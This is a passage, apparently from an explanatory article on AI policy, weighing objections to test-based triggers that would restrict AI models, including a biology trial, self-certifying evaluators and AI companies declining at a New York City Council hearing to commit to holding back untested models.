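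People who expect AI to spread slowly worry instead that tests make it look more capable than it is. In the biology trial, models that did well on written questions gave beginners no clear help in the laboratory. A trigger based on written questions would have restricted those models for an ability beginners apparently couldn't use. A trigger based on the trial would have been fairer but slower. Those who fear losing to China object that a trigger would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

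Critics of the companies ask who would choose the tests, run them and pay for them. This is a practical worry because Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves. Companies could also adopt binding triggers without waiting for a law, but they have been moving away from them. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests.
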